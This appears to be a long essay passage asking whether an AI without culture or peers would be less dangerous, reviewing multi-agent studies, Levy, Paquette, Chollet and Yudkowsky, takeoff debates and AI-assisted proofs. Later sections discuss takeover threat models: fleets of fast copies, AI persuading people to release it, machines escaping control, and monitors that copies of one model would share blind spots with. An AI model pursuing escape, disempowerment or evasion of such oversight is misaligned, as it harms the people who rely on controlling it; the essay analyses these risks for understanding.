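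The group settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. This bias developed through the agents' interactions, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed it. When the researchers then added enough agents that always used a rival letter, the rest of the group switched to it.

These groups had a culture by Whiten, Biro and colleagues' definition, because repeated social learning spread a behaviour through the group. This happened even though the members were copies of one model, because each copy's memory held different encounters. But the culture wasn't cumulative, because the winning letter was no better than the others.

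Contact alone may not be enough even for this. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million registered accounts. They found that the agents posted and commented a great deal but hardly influenced one another. The agents didn't adapt to feedback or to the agents they talked to, no lasting leaders emerged, and the network had no shared memory of which members or posts mattered. *Form Without Function* (2026), also about Moltbook, mentions earlier research that did find reproducible social structures there, so the question isn't settled. If Li and colleagues are right, the likely explanation is that the agents in the letter game got points for matching and could see what had worked, while Moltbook's agents had little reason to agree on anything.

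Lee, Bu and colleagues argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that no true society of AI agents exists yet. They say a society needs a large population of members who have their own objectives, share rules, can decide independently, and keep interacting over time. By this standard, agents that write software together aren't a society, because they serve a single goal. But a group can develop culture without meeting this standard. For example, a team of engineers with one goal can still build up knowledge that no member had at the start.

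### Several voices in one model

A single model may get some of the benefits of a group by arguing with itself. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied the text that models write while working towards an answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and to similar models without extra training in reasoning. The reasoning models were much more likely to ask and answer their own questions, change perspective and reconcile conflicting ideas, even when their texts were no longer than the other models' texts. A separate AI system read the texts and identified several distinct voices in them, such as one that proposed ideas and one that checked them.

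To test whether this style causes better reasoning, the researchers amplified an internal feature of a smaller model that is active for words like "Oh!" in conversation. The model's accuracy on arithmetic puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. Suppressing the feature lowered it to 23.8 percent. When they trained a small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and the right format, it began to question and contradict itself. Models first trained on written dialogues also learned faster than models first trained on monologues. With one type of model, the dialogue group reached 40 percent accuracy while the monologue group levelled off at around 18 percent.

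The effect on accuracy looks real, but calling the voices a society is partly a choice of words. Someone who writes "wait, that can't be right" may just be checking her work. All the voices come from the same parameters, so none can add information that isn't already in the model, just as neither side in AlphaZero's games had knowledge that the other lacked. The models had also learned from human text what an argument sounds like. The results suggest that a mind without peers can imitate a group's discussion but can't gain a group's extra knowledge by doing so.

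### One agent or a team?

Developers often report that a team of agents does better than a single agent, but the team usually uses more computation too. To test whether the teamwork itself helps, researchers have to give the single agent as much computation as the team.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, did this for questions that require combining several facts. They gave one agent and several kinds of team the same budget of text for reasoning. Except at the very smallest budget, which was too short for useful reasoning, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. Their explanation comes from information theory. If one agent can see all the evidence C, and team members pass on messages M based on C, then M can't contain more information about the correct answer Y than C does:

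I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Notes on a case file can't contain more information about the case than the file itself, but they may be more useful if the file is so long or confusing that the reader misses things. Tran and Kiela predict that teams of AI agents become competitive with a single agent in such cases.

Whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents and teams in 260 set-ups with matched amounts of computing. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than one agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. At planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. Adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of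 a task. That threshold is a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in results.

Large teams also need more coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in web development, text processed per agent was lowest in teams of about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single attempt by one model, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the single model could answer several times and take a vote. Across 474 comparisons in which the single model used such a vote or had the same budget as the team, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. However, six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so they may not be typical of the field.

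The agents in one experiment were bad at sharing information, although teams should do best when their members know different things. Five copies of a small model had to choose between four options. Each copy received some evidence that the others lacked, and the evidence they all received favoured a wrong option. After debating, they chose correctly 18 percent of the time, worse than guessing, while one copy with all the evidence was right 92.5 percent of the time. All five copies mentioned all their private evidence in only 6 percent of cases. In a test with 50 questions, a larger model did no better at sharing its evidence and did not share most of its reasoning.

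Current evidence gives little support to the idea that an AI system needs other agents to solve a problem it has already been given. It is less informative about culture, because most of these tests last for a single task, while human groups gain most from members who have had different experiences and from knowledge that outlives the people who found it. Tests that give teams and single agents equal computing also leave out a practical advantage of teams, whose agents can work at the same time and finish sooner.

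### Four cases

| System | Human data | Peers | How its discoveries can spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play program | None beyond the rules | None, unless copies of itself count | People can study its play or copy its parameters |
| One offline language model | A great deal, up to the end of its training | None, though it can argue with itself | Only if someone saves what it writes |
| Fleet of identical copies | The same | Many, but with nearly the same knowledge | Shared files, transcripts or merged parameters |
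| Mixed team of agents working with people | A great deal, with new material arriving | Other models and people | All of these, and through people's own work |

The self-play program has almost no culture, while the offline model can draw on the human writing it learned from but receives nothing new.

The fleet is harder to classify as solitary or social. The copies start out identical, so they have nothing to learn from one another, and the fleet is more like one mind working in many places than a society. It becomes more social as the copies gain different experiences and share them. If the system constantly merges their parameters, the copies become more alike again, but each benefits from what the others have learned. A fleet with good shared memory could therefore accumulate knowledge without further contact with people.

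The mixed team isn't solitary in either sense. People give it new problems, check its answers and build on its results, and it can do the same for them. The team belongs to an existing society, even if Lee and colleagues might not call the team itself one. Many AI systems now work roughly this way, and moving a system from one row of the table to another may take only an internet connection or a shared folder.

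## Would a solitary AI at human level be less dangerous?

When Levy published his argument in 2016, no machine had anything like general intelligence. He assumed that developers would build one this century and that it would pass the Turing test by conversing well enough that people mistake it for a person. He then asked whether it would have power over people if it relied on processing power alone. This machine is solitary in two senses, as it has neither human data nor peers.

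### Levy's argument

Writers use "the singularity" for two events that Levy wants to keep apart. In one, machines become far more intelligent than people. In the other, people's fate comes to depend on machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. He expects the first event this century but thinks the second may take much longer, for these reasons:

1. Humans owe their success as a species mostly to cumulative culture. Intelligence was necessary but not sufficient.
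2. So a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence doesn't thereby gain what made humans successful.
3. People expect it to dominate anyway mainly because they wrongly credit human success to intelligence.
4. So an AI outside culture is probably less of a threat than people tend to think.

He calls the mistaken view in premise 3 the "Martian model", after the film *The Martian*, whose stranded hero survives by working everything out scientifically. Real explorers mostly fared worse, as the deaths of Franklin's men suggest. In one imitation experiment Levy cites, an experimenter pulled in sweets using a rake with its tines pointing down, so many slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and got more sweets, while children copied the inefficient method. He infers that for humans, picking up local methods has generally worked better than thinking things through.

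Others still hold views related to his. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object to any comparison between AI and the intelligence of individual people.

Premise 1 is more convincing as a comparison with earlier people than with apes. Levy says that human problem-solving isn't very much more impressive than a gorilla's, but that is hard to reconcile with how much good individual guesses added in the totem pole game.

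The step from 3 to 4 is weaker. Refuting one reason to expect an intelligent machine to become powerful doesn't show that it won't, because there may be other reasons. Levy accepts this, pointing out that people can outcompete birds without learning to fly. He wants readers to hesitate before assuming that superintelligence would bring mastery over people, but says he has no decisive argument that it wouldn't.

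### Fewer biases, but no complete search

A machine might need culture less than people do if it lacked the weaknesses that culture helps them overcome. One of these is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Groups can correct for it, as when two scientists favour rival hypotheses and each looks hard for faults in the other's. A solitary machine could avoid the bias without a group if developers built it to look equally hard for evidence for and against each hypothesis.

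Levy replies that some biases may be worth keeping, because people who each fight for their own view may explore more possibilities together than people who are all neutral. That is plausible, but it compares two kinds of group, so it doesn't show that a biased group would do better than a single unbiased mind. Developers could also tell copies of a model to defend opposing views, though this might not work well, since debating copies sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

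His other reply is that no processor is fast enough to consider everything that might be relevant. The choice of a restaurant could depend on the price, the food, the weather, the distance, one's plans for afterwards and endless other things. If each of n considerations may or may not matter, there are 2ⁿ combinations to check. Thirty considerations give about a billion combinations, and a processor 1,000 times faster could handle only ten more in the same time. So machines also need shortcuts, which sometimes lead to mistakes.

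This shows that a machine would make mistakes, but not that it would make as many as people do. No person, or even a society of billions, can check every combination either. Chess has too many possible games for any computer to search, yet AlphaZero plays much better than any human.

Levy also considers how fast the world changes. Copying others works best when conditions change at a moderate speed. If they change very fast, old solutions stop working and a mind that invents new ones has the advantage, which could favour an intelligent machine. Levy answers that the internet now spreads new ideas quickly enough for human culture to keep up. But a machine can read the internet too, so this gives people no particular advantage.

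### A machine could take up culture

Levy thinks machines could in principle have a cumulative culture, and that those that did could surpass people. He says that if the world stopped changing, a machine that had read everything people had digitized would have nearly all of human culture as well as greater intelligence, which would make it more powerful than people. He thinks this is very unlikely, because the world is changing faster than ever and a machine with only old books would fall behind. Some skills, he adds, may also be impossible to learn from books.

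But a developer can keep a machine up to date with a changing world by letting it search the web, or can train a successor on newer text. In an endnote, Levy imagines machines that are more intelligent than people and keep up with all human cultural innovations, and he accepts that these machines would have the greater intellectual powers. He stays optimistic because he thinks they would want to preserve the variety of human thought, but that argument doesn't depend on machines lacking culture.

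This concession matters more now than it did in 2016. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that language models can arguably pass the Turing test, though they think passing it means less than people expected. The first machines to meet Levy's test of general intelligence, then, are arguably ones that learned from human culture. Levy's argument is about a generally intelligent machine with no culture, which nobody has built yet.

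### Can a machine learn from text alone?

Paquette (2020), in *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence*, makes a stronger claim, that a machine with no social contact could never acquire knowledge in the first place. He is arguing against a scenario in which one AI system reads everything people have written, improves itself within days or even minutes, and disables its rivals. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

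1. Words have no meaning of their own. They mean what a community has agreed they mean.
2. So nobody can learn their meaning without dealing with someone who already knows it. A book in Russian or Chinese may contain a lot of knowledge, but it is useless to a reader who can't connect the words to anything familiar.
3. So a system can't acquire any knowledge just by crawling through data.
4. People would have to teach it first, which is slow. Paquette doubts that they could give it the equivalent of a high school education in less than a year, and thinks that reading every book would take at least another year.

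Language models come close to a direct test of point 3, and they count heavily against it. A model starts with random parameters, and nobody tells it what any word means. To predict how "she ate the soup with a" continues, it has to learn that soup goes with spoons. Learning patterns like this from hundreds of billions of words is enough for a model to answer questions, write programs and translate Russian and Chinese. A person with one Russian book probably fails because the book contains too few clues, and a large enough library would provide them.

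Teaching isn't the bottleneck that Paquette expected, either. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 2,000 years to get through 300 billion words, but developers can train a model on that much text in months.

Reading counts as social learning under the wide definition, since other people wrote the text. But if the claim is defended this way, a system can get all the social contact it needs by downloading a library, and the claim is no longer a reason to think a system that runs alone is less dangerous. Paquette himself gives reading as an example of a "cognitive" rather than a social interaction, although he allows the categories to overlap.

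He also distinguishes knowledge from understanding, which he thinks requires senses. On this view, nobody can understand "water" without having seen, touched or tasted it. Language models may not understand water, but one that can write software that shuts down a city's water supply would still endanger the people who live there.

Paquette could still be right that a single system won't suddenly leave everyone else behind. Language models have improved over years, at several companies. But his reason for ruling the scenario out no longer holds, and the scenario still has defenders. In it, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. Steven Byrnes calls this a "brain in a box in a basement" in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects superintelligence to come from AI that works more like a brain, not from language models. If so, the gradual progress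 of language models is little evidence of how suddenly superintelligence would arrive.

Paquette also does not think that AI in general is safe. He thinks an intelligence explosion among many systems would pose a real control problem, and warns that if people enslaved superintelligent machines, the machines would eventually escape and have good reason to destroy them.

### Intelligence, techne and power

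A machine could know a lot and still be unable to do much with it. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using things such as technology. Human intelligence has changed little over history, while human techne has grown enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. Jebari and Lundborg infer that if machines overtook people in techne, the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive, which would give human organizations a chance to control it.

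This makes sense if machines improve at a steady rate, because a wider range takes longer to cross, but the rate might not be steady. People differ in techne partly because they have different tools and training. An engineer with a workshop can do things that an equally clever person without one can't. A machine that already has the engineer's knowledge could cross much of the range in an afternoon if somebody gave it access to a workshop.

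Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that humans are powerful because of their technology, since people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors. This is close to Levy's first premise, but they draw practical advice from it. In their account, greater capability brings AI systems power, which may lead to a loss of control. They conclude that people can let AI become more capable while limiting its power, for example by giving each system access only to what its task requires.

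They go further and deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that this is true by definition, because if the comparison is always with a person plus an AI, every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person. After losing to a computer in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for some years that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. According to the reply, by about 2013 the human had become useless and could match the computer only by playing whatever it recommended.

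Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people have little to add to AI in chess, but think this is because chess rewards speed, which most real tasks don't. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The same reply cites findings that language models have overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting and may match expert forecasters by mid-2027. It also cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than a human in debate when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. Neither result refutes the prediction yet, because models that match expert forecasters still wouldn't be beating them, and success in debate doesn't show that GPT-4 could get people to act against their own interests.

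The dispute about how far AI could surpass people is mostly about machines well beyond human level. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project mocks the idea that superintelligence is incoherent by citing a paper that "proves", with the same kind of reasoning, that no machine could be larger than a human. Like intelligence, size has many dimensions, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. AI Futures Project also sees no reason why the limit of what is possible should be at human level. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never proposed a biological ceiling, because they expect human abilities to keep rising with better tools, including AI.

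The distinction between intelligence and power is more useful for an AI at about human level. Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. For example, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but a country with many inventors like him built an empire. Patel therefore expects people to lose out to automated firms rather than to one AI that outthinks everybody. A reader of Patel's blog replied that this shouldn't reassure anyone, because a single AI that can copy itself and share its memories is already a collective.

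### One mind, then ten thousand

Imagine a mind about as good at solving new problems as an intelligent adult, placed first in an empty world. It has a robot body that doesn't wear out, but no language, books, tools or company. Levy's argument works well in this case. Even if the mind never forgets anything, it has to discover everything for itself, including how to count, which the Nicaraguan home-signers hadn't managed even though they lived among people who could. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered centuries of Go knowledge alone, but it could play millions of games and find out immediately who had won. A mind learning to smelt iron would get far slower and less helpful feedback. If people landed a century later, they would probably find one ingenious toolmaker and have little to fear from it.

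The same mind would be more dangerous on Earth with the human record and an internet connection. It would know about metals, vaccines and computer security from the start, and the tools it needed would already exist. It would lack some skills that nobody has written down, but not the culture whose absence made it harmless in the empty world. It would still be only one mind working at human speed, with no more money or authority than people gave it, so it would be about as dangerous as an extremely well-read stranger. It could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into a hospital's computers, but it couldn't overpower eight billion people, because they outnumber it and control most of what it would need.

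Finally, copy the mind 10,000 times and run each copy at ten times human speed. Together the copies do

10,000 × 10 = 100,000

years of work per year. This counts a year as continuous work. Measured against an employee who works 2,000 hours a year, the figure would be more than four times higher.

Each copy does only ten years of work in a calendar year, so the fleet is like a research institute with 10,000 staff working for a decade, not a civilization developing for 100,000 years. Waiting for physical experiments also slows the fleet down. Suppose a project takes a person ten years, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. At ten times the speed, the thinking takes 0.9 years but the waiting still takes one, so the project takes 1.9 years, which is only about five times as fast as the person.

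Shared errors reduce the value of the copies further. If n copies each estimate something, and r is the average correlation between their errors, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. For 10,000 copies, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent estimates |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
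| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.1, averaging estimates from a million copies would be only about as accurate as averaging ten independent estimates. For a hard question of judgement, such as whether a rival is bluffing, most of the copies would add almost nothing.

The discount is much smaller for work that the copies can divide up. Suppose they search a large body of software for security flaws, and a shared blind spot makes them all miss 30 percent. They can still find the other 70 percent quickly, and an attacker may need only one flaw. The blind spot would be more of a problem for defenders, who have to find every flaw. So shared errors make the copies less wise, but not much less dangerous at tasks where a single success is enough.

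Real fleets could be much larger than this one. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a future model running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world might slow them down. One million copies at ten times human speed would do 10 million years of work per year. If 99 percent of that work were duplicated or wasted, 100,000 years would remain. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that machines with merely human-like skills would be a problem for all of civilization if they were about as numerous as humans and wanted to disempower us.

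The argument from culture therefore no longer applies once the mind has the human record, even if nobody has copied the mind yet. After that, people are safe only because the mind is alone and slow, but it can be copied and run on faster hardware. Today's language models start out with that record, and their owners already run many copies of them.

A fleet would still need access to things like money, accounts and equipment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the environment in which people deploy AI systems as one factor in a loss of control, alongside what the systems can do, such as deceiving people and copying themselves, and whether they tend to use those abilities against human control. Ten thousand copies on sealed computers could do very little unless they persuaded somebody to let them out. But many systems are useful only with such access, so their owners have good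 reason to grant it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people and groups can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence.

The two sides of the dispute over superintelligence agree more about human-level AI than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs. AI Futures Project agrees that such measures can work while AI is close to human level, but disagrees with them about how long it will stay there.

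The measures also have to keep up with the number of copies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to monitor and restrain them, and notes that even limited systems can be hard to control at sufficient scale. Suppose checking a piece of work takes 1 percent of the time a person would need to do it. Then 10,000 copies working at ten times human speed would keep 1,000 reviewers busy around the clock, and a million copies would need 100,000. The owner would probably turn to AI reviewers, and if these were copies of the same model, they would tend to miss the same things.

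## Would a solitary AI remain limited beyond human level?

A human-level AI working alone has little chance of overpowering humanity, but it might not stay at human level. Writers who expect an "intelligence explosion" imagine people building a system slightly better than themselves at solving problems, including designing AI. That system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and soon the latest system is far more capable than any human. The philosopher David Thorstad lists many defenders of this idea or something close to it, including the mathematician I. J. Good, Bostrom and Russell. If they are right, a lack of culture might limit a solitary AI only briefly.

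### Can one mind raise itself?

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He thinks human intelligence lies mostly in civilization, which includes books, mathematics, computers and other people. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Even today, people with very high IQs don't take over the world. He argues that no individual could build an AI more intelligent than a human, because that takes countless people and a very long time. Chollet concludes that a superhuman AI couldn't build a more intelligent AI alone. It would contribute to civilization, as people do, and progress would continue at roughly its old pace because each improvement runs into a new bottleneck.

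Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of AI, published the reply. Yudkowsky aimed only to test Chollet's arguments, not to prove that an intelligence explosion will happen.

One of those arguments uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when we average over every possible problem. Chollet infers that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replies with an example about coins. After M heads and N tails, a rule devised by Thomas Bayes and known by Laplace's name gives the next toss a probability of

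(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

of coming up heads. After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. A rule that always answers 73 percent works perfectly for one particular coin, but Laplace's rule learns the bias of any coin within a few hundred tosses. A person can do something more general still, and notice that heads and tails are alternating. These methods have no advantage if we average over all possible sequences, because most of those have no pattern. The real world is full of patterns, so some minds can be much more general than others in practice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also dismisses this use of the theorem, which he calls trivial. On this point Chollet seems to be simply wrong.

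Chollet also cites children who grew up without human culture and never developed human intelligence. Yudkowsky compares them to animals that grow up in the dark. The visual cortex doesn't develop properly without light, but that doesn't mean the light contains the instructions for seeing. Animals evolved with light always present, and human children have always grown up among people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them. This is a good reply, and it also applies to the Romanian orphans and the Nicaraguan home-signers. Their difficulties show what human brains need, but an engineer might design a mind with different needs.

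For similar reasons, the limits of human geniuses are weak evidence that a solitary AI would be limited. John von Neumann was a brilliant mathematician, but his brain wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. Yudkowsky points out that no person could have reinvented all of Go alone and then beaten the masters, yet AlphaGo Zero did so in three days.

In discussing civilization's advantage over any single mind, Yudkowsky cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. He infers that human brains don't combine very efficiently, because people can share their thoughts only through slow, narrow channels such as speech. But Kasparov had learned from generations of other players, so the game is better evidence about whether one expert can beat a crowd than about whether one mind can do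 without culture.

Yudkowsky is least convincing about bottlenecks. He says the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways around obstacles, and he expects a clever machine to do the same. But he largely accepts Chollet's claim that scientific progress has recently been linear. He blames this mainly on human bureaucracies, which a single agent wouldn't have, but offers no evidence for that explanation here. Progress may also have slowed because the easy discoveries run out, which he admits may be happening in physics. That would slow down a machine too.

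Since 2017, AI systems have begun to help design their successors, but inside companies that supply the chips, the data and thousands of staff. That looks more like Chollet's picture than like a lone mind improving itself. But Epoch AI's evidence that AI progress has accelerated counts against his claim that such feedback leads only to steady progress. Chollet gives good reasons to expect self-improvement to need outside resources, but not to expect it to be slow. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction about experience. A mind needs some experience to learn a new task, but that could be three days' worth or thirty years' worth.

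### Does the human leap predict a sudden jump?

Many of Yudkowsky's replies rely on the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two lines split only a few million years ago, and human brains are about three times as large but built on much the same plan. Yet only humans have reached the Moon. If a modest change in the brain brought humans so much power, a modest change in an AI might bring it as much, perhaps within months or days.

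Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has an influential objection, which Richard Ngo quotes and criticizes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that evolution favoured whatever helped an individual chimpanzee leave more descendants, not technology, science or culture, and that an individual gains little by passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture could therefore have gone unused for a long time. Once circumstances changed and these abilities helped individuals reproduce, evolution could improve them quickly.

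Something similar happens in engineering. Suppose car makers spend decades increasing speed and ignore fuel use. If petrol then becomes very expensive, fuel economy may improve dramatically within a few years, because nobody has made the easy improvements. Speed will keep improving gradually, since engineers have been working on it all along. Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to grow like the speed of cars, without a sudden leap, because developers always want their systems to be useful.

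Ngo thinks this argument depends on two claims. The first is that some simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, which he gives a 50 percent chance. The second is that developers consistently find the simple, powerful changes to their own systems, which he gives a 30 percent chance. He calls both numbers very rough.

On chimpanzees, he considers three explanations for why they lack advanced cultural skills, and estimates how likely each is to be the most important:

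- Such skills aren't much use to an animal without better general or social abilities (40 percent).
- They would be useful, but evolution doesn't select for them directly, for instance because language needs both a speaker and a listener (45 percent).
- They are too complex for such an animal to evolve (15 percent).

Christiano's argument depends on the explanation about selection. If instead cultural skills are useless until an animal is clever in other ways, then a sharp rise in usefulness may be a feature of intelligence itself, and AI could go through it too. The simulations of cumulative culture give this possibility some support, since culture grew rapidly in them only once copying was accurate enough.

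Ngo points out that AI developers can miss good ideas for years. Many researchers dismissed neural networks, the kind of system behind today's AI, after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Developers also set up a training process that finds a network's details for them, and they often don't understand the result, so they might overlook a simple change that would make it much better. Cheaper computing could make the eventual improvement more sudden, because developers who find an idea late can apply far more computing power to it.

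If both of Ngo's conditions must hold and they are independent, the chance that Christiano's argument works is only 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent. One reader of the essay made a similar calculation and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo sensibly replied that he was rebutting a rebuttal of one piece of evidence for the original claim, so even a strong point shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Another reader objected that developers needn't be better at searching than evolution was, as long as they keep judging their systems by usefulness, which evolution never did. This seems right, but it makes a leap less likely without ruling one out.

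### Two conclusions from the same history

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives a different reply to the chimpanzee comparison, arguing that the human leap came from culture and that AI can't repeat it because AI already has the results. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly expand across many fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Pope argues that the human leap was large because nearly everything animals learned was lost when they died, until culture preserved some of it.

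AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing into one large model instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. They do usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope says that each uses so much more computing than the last that reusing the old work wouldn't help much. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier ones together used

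1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

as much as the newest, so saving everything they had learned would add about 11 percent. This part of the argument is weaker than it was in 2023, because some newer models, such as GPT-5, used less computing to learn to predict text than their predecessors did. But even if successive models used equal amounts, saving the work of the previous one would only double the total. That is nothing like the gain humans made.

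Pope compares learning about AI from evolution to learning about car safety from a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. The only lesson for other car makers is not to use landmines.

That goes too far, because we don't know exactly how the human leap happened. Chimpanzees and bumblebees can also learn skills from one another that they fail to invent, so passing on knowledge wasn't new or unique to humans. Something else must have made it so much more productive in people, perhaps language or better reasoning. Until we know what that was, we can't be sure that AI has gone through the same change.

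Other people accept that culture explains the leap and conclude that AI might advance faster because of it. The first humans who could learn well from others had very little to learn, and their descendants took thousands of years to build up knowledge. A machine that reached a similar threshold would have the entire human record to learn from. It might also be better than people at working out which parts of that record are true. For example, the Fijian women who avoid toxic fish disagree about why they do so, but a machine with knowledge of the chemistry could keep the useful taboos and drop the rest.

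Today's language models make this a practical concern. They are trained on the written record of human knowledge, but they usually don't carry what they work out in one conversation into the next. If developers solved that problem, a model could build on its own discoveries before anyone trained a successor. For a single system, that would be much like the change from learning that is lost when an animal dies to learning that accumulates.

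Pope accepts that takeoff could still be fast for reasons with no parallel in evolution. AI systems could do more and more of the research that improves AI, or seek data that would give them new skills, for example by running a rapid series of biology experiments. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap in capability and to leave people time to test their safety methods along the way.

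The history of apes and humans gives little guidance about how fast AI will progress, and even less reason to expect an AI to remain limited. If humans gained their power through individual ability, a machine with more ability could gain more power. If they gained it through culture, any machine with access to recorded human knowledge starts with much of what made humans powerful.

### Speed, numbers and quality

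Whether an AI's ability can replace a society may depend on the kind of ability it has. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and works best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

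Speed can replace a lot of labour. One mind running a million times faster than a human would do about a million years of thinking per year, a tenth as much as ten million full-time researchers. It might still achieve more than they do, because each of its thoughts could build on all the earlier ones, while people duplicate one another's work and spend years training their replacements. But thinking faster doesn't give a mind a wider variety of approaches. If its approach is bad, it gets stuck sooner and may not notice. In the experiments with generations of artificial learners, a lone learner that had settled on bad habits fell behind a newcomer that had trained for much less time.

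A mind that thinks better, not just faster, is the more serious challenge to the claim that intelligence depends on social learning. A chimpanzee thinking a million times faster would probably still not discover calculus, and neither would a million chimpanzees. Some ideas may be beyond people in the same way. If so, a single mind that could grasp them could do things that no human society could match by adding members or time. The line between speed and quality is blurred, however, because a person with enough paper and time could in principle carry out any computer program by hand, including one for a superintelligent mind. A single thought might take longer than a lifetime to work through.

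EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines the term as a system that vastly outperforms every current system across many very general fields, so a team of AI agents that does slightly better than its members wouldn't qualify. The members of such a system would have peers, so in that sense it wouldn't be solitary, but this may not make much difference to everyone else. Yudkowsky argues that if a system pursues its goals coherently, it matters little whether we think of it as one agent or a hundred. A machine that needed a society could perhaps create one from modified copies of itself, and people outside would still face a single opponent.

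### What the proofs of 2026 show

Mathematics is one place to test whether a machine can go beyond what a whole community of people has achieved. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The next day the proof was available in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI describes the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Mathematicians had already shown that local smoothing would settle other famous problems, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. People did not prove the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions until 2025, and the new result covers every dimension.

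A month later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in an account that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

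Mathematicians had shared their results freely for 167 years without proving the hypothesis. This is strong evidence that more ability can achieve what more people and time had not. It would be hard to argue, as Chollet does, that a single system can't get much further than civilization has in any field that matters.

But the systems relied heavily on that civilization. People had posed both questions and recognized that they were worth answering. The models had learned from the human record, which includes many partial results and whole branches of mathematics that didn't exist in 1859. People had also created Lean and its large library of checked theorems, and an expert helped choose the direction of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. A "system" also doesn't have to be a single mind, since a developer can set many copies to work on one problem.

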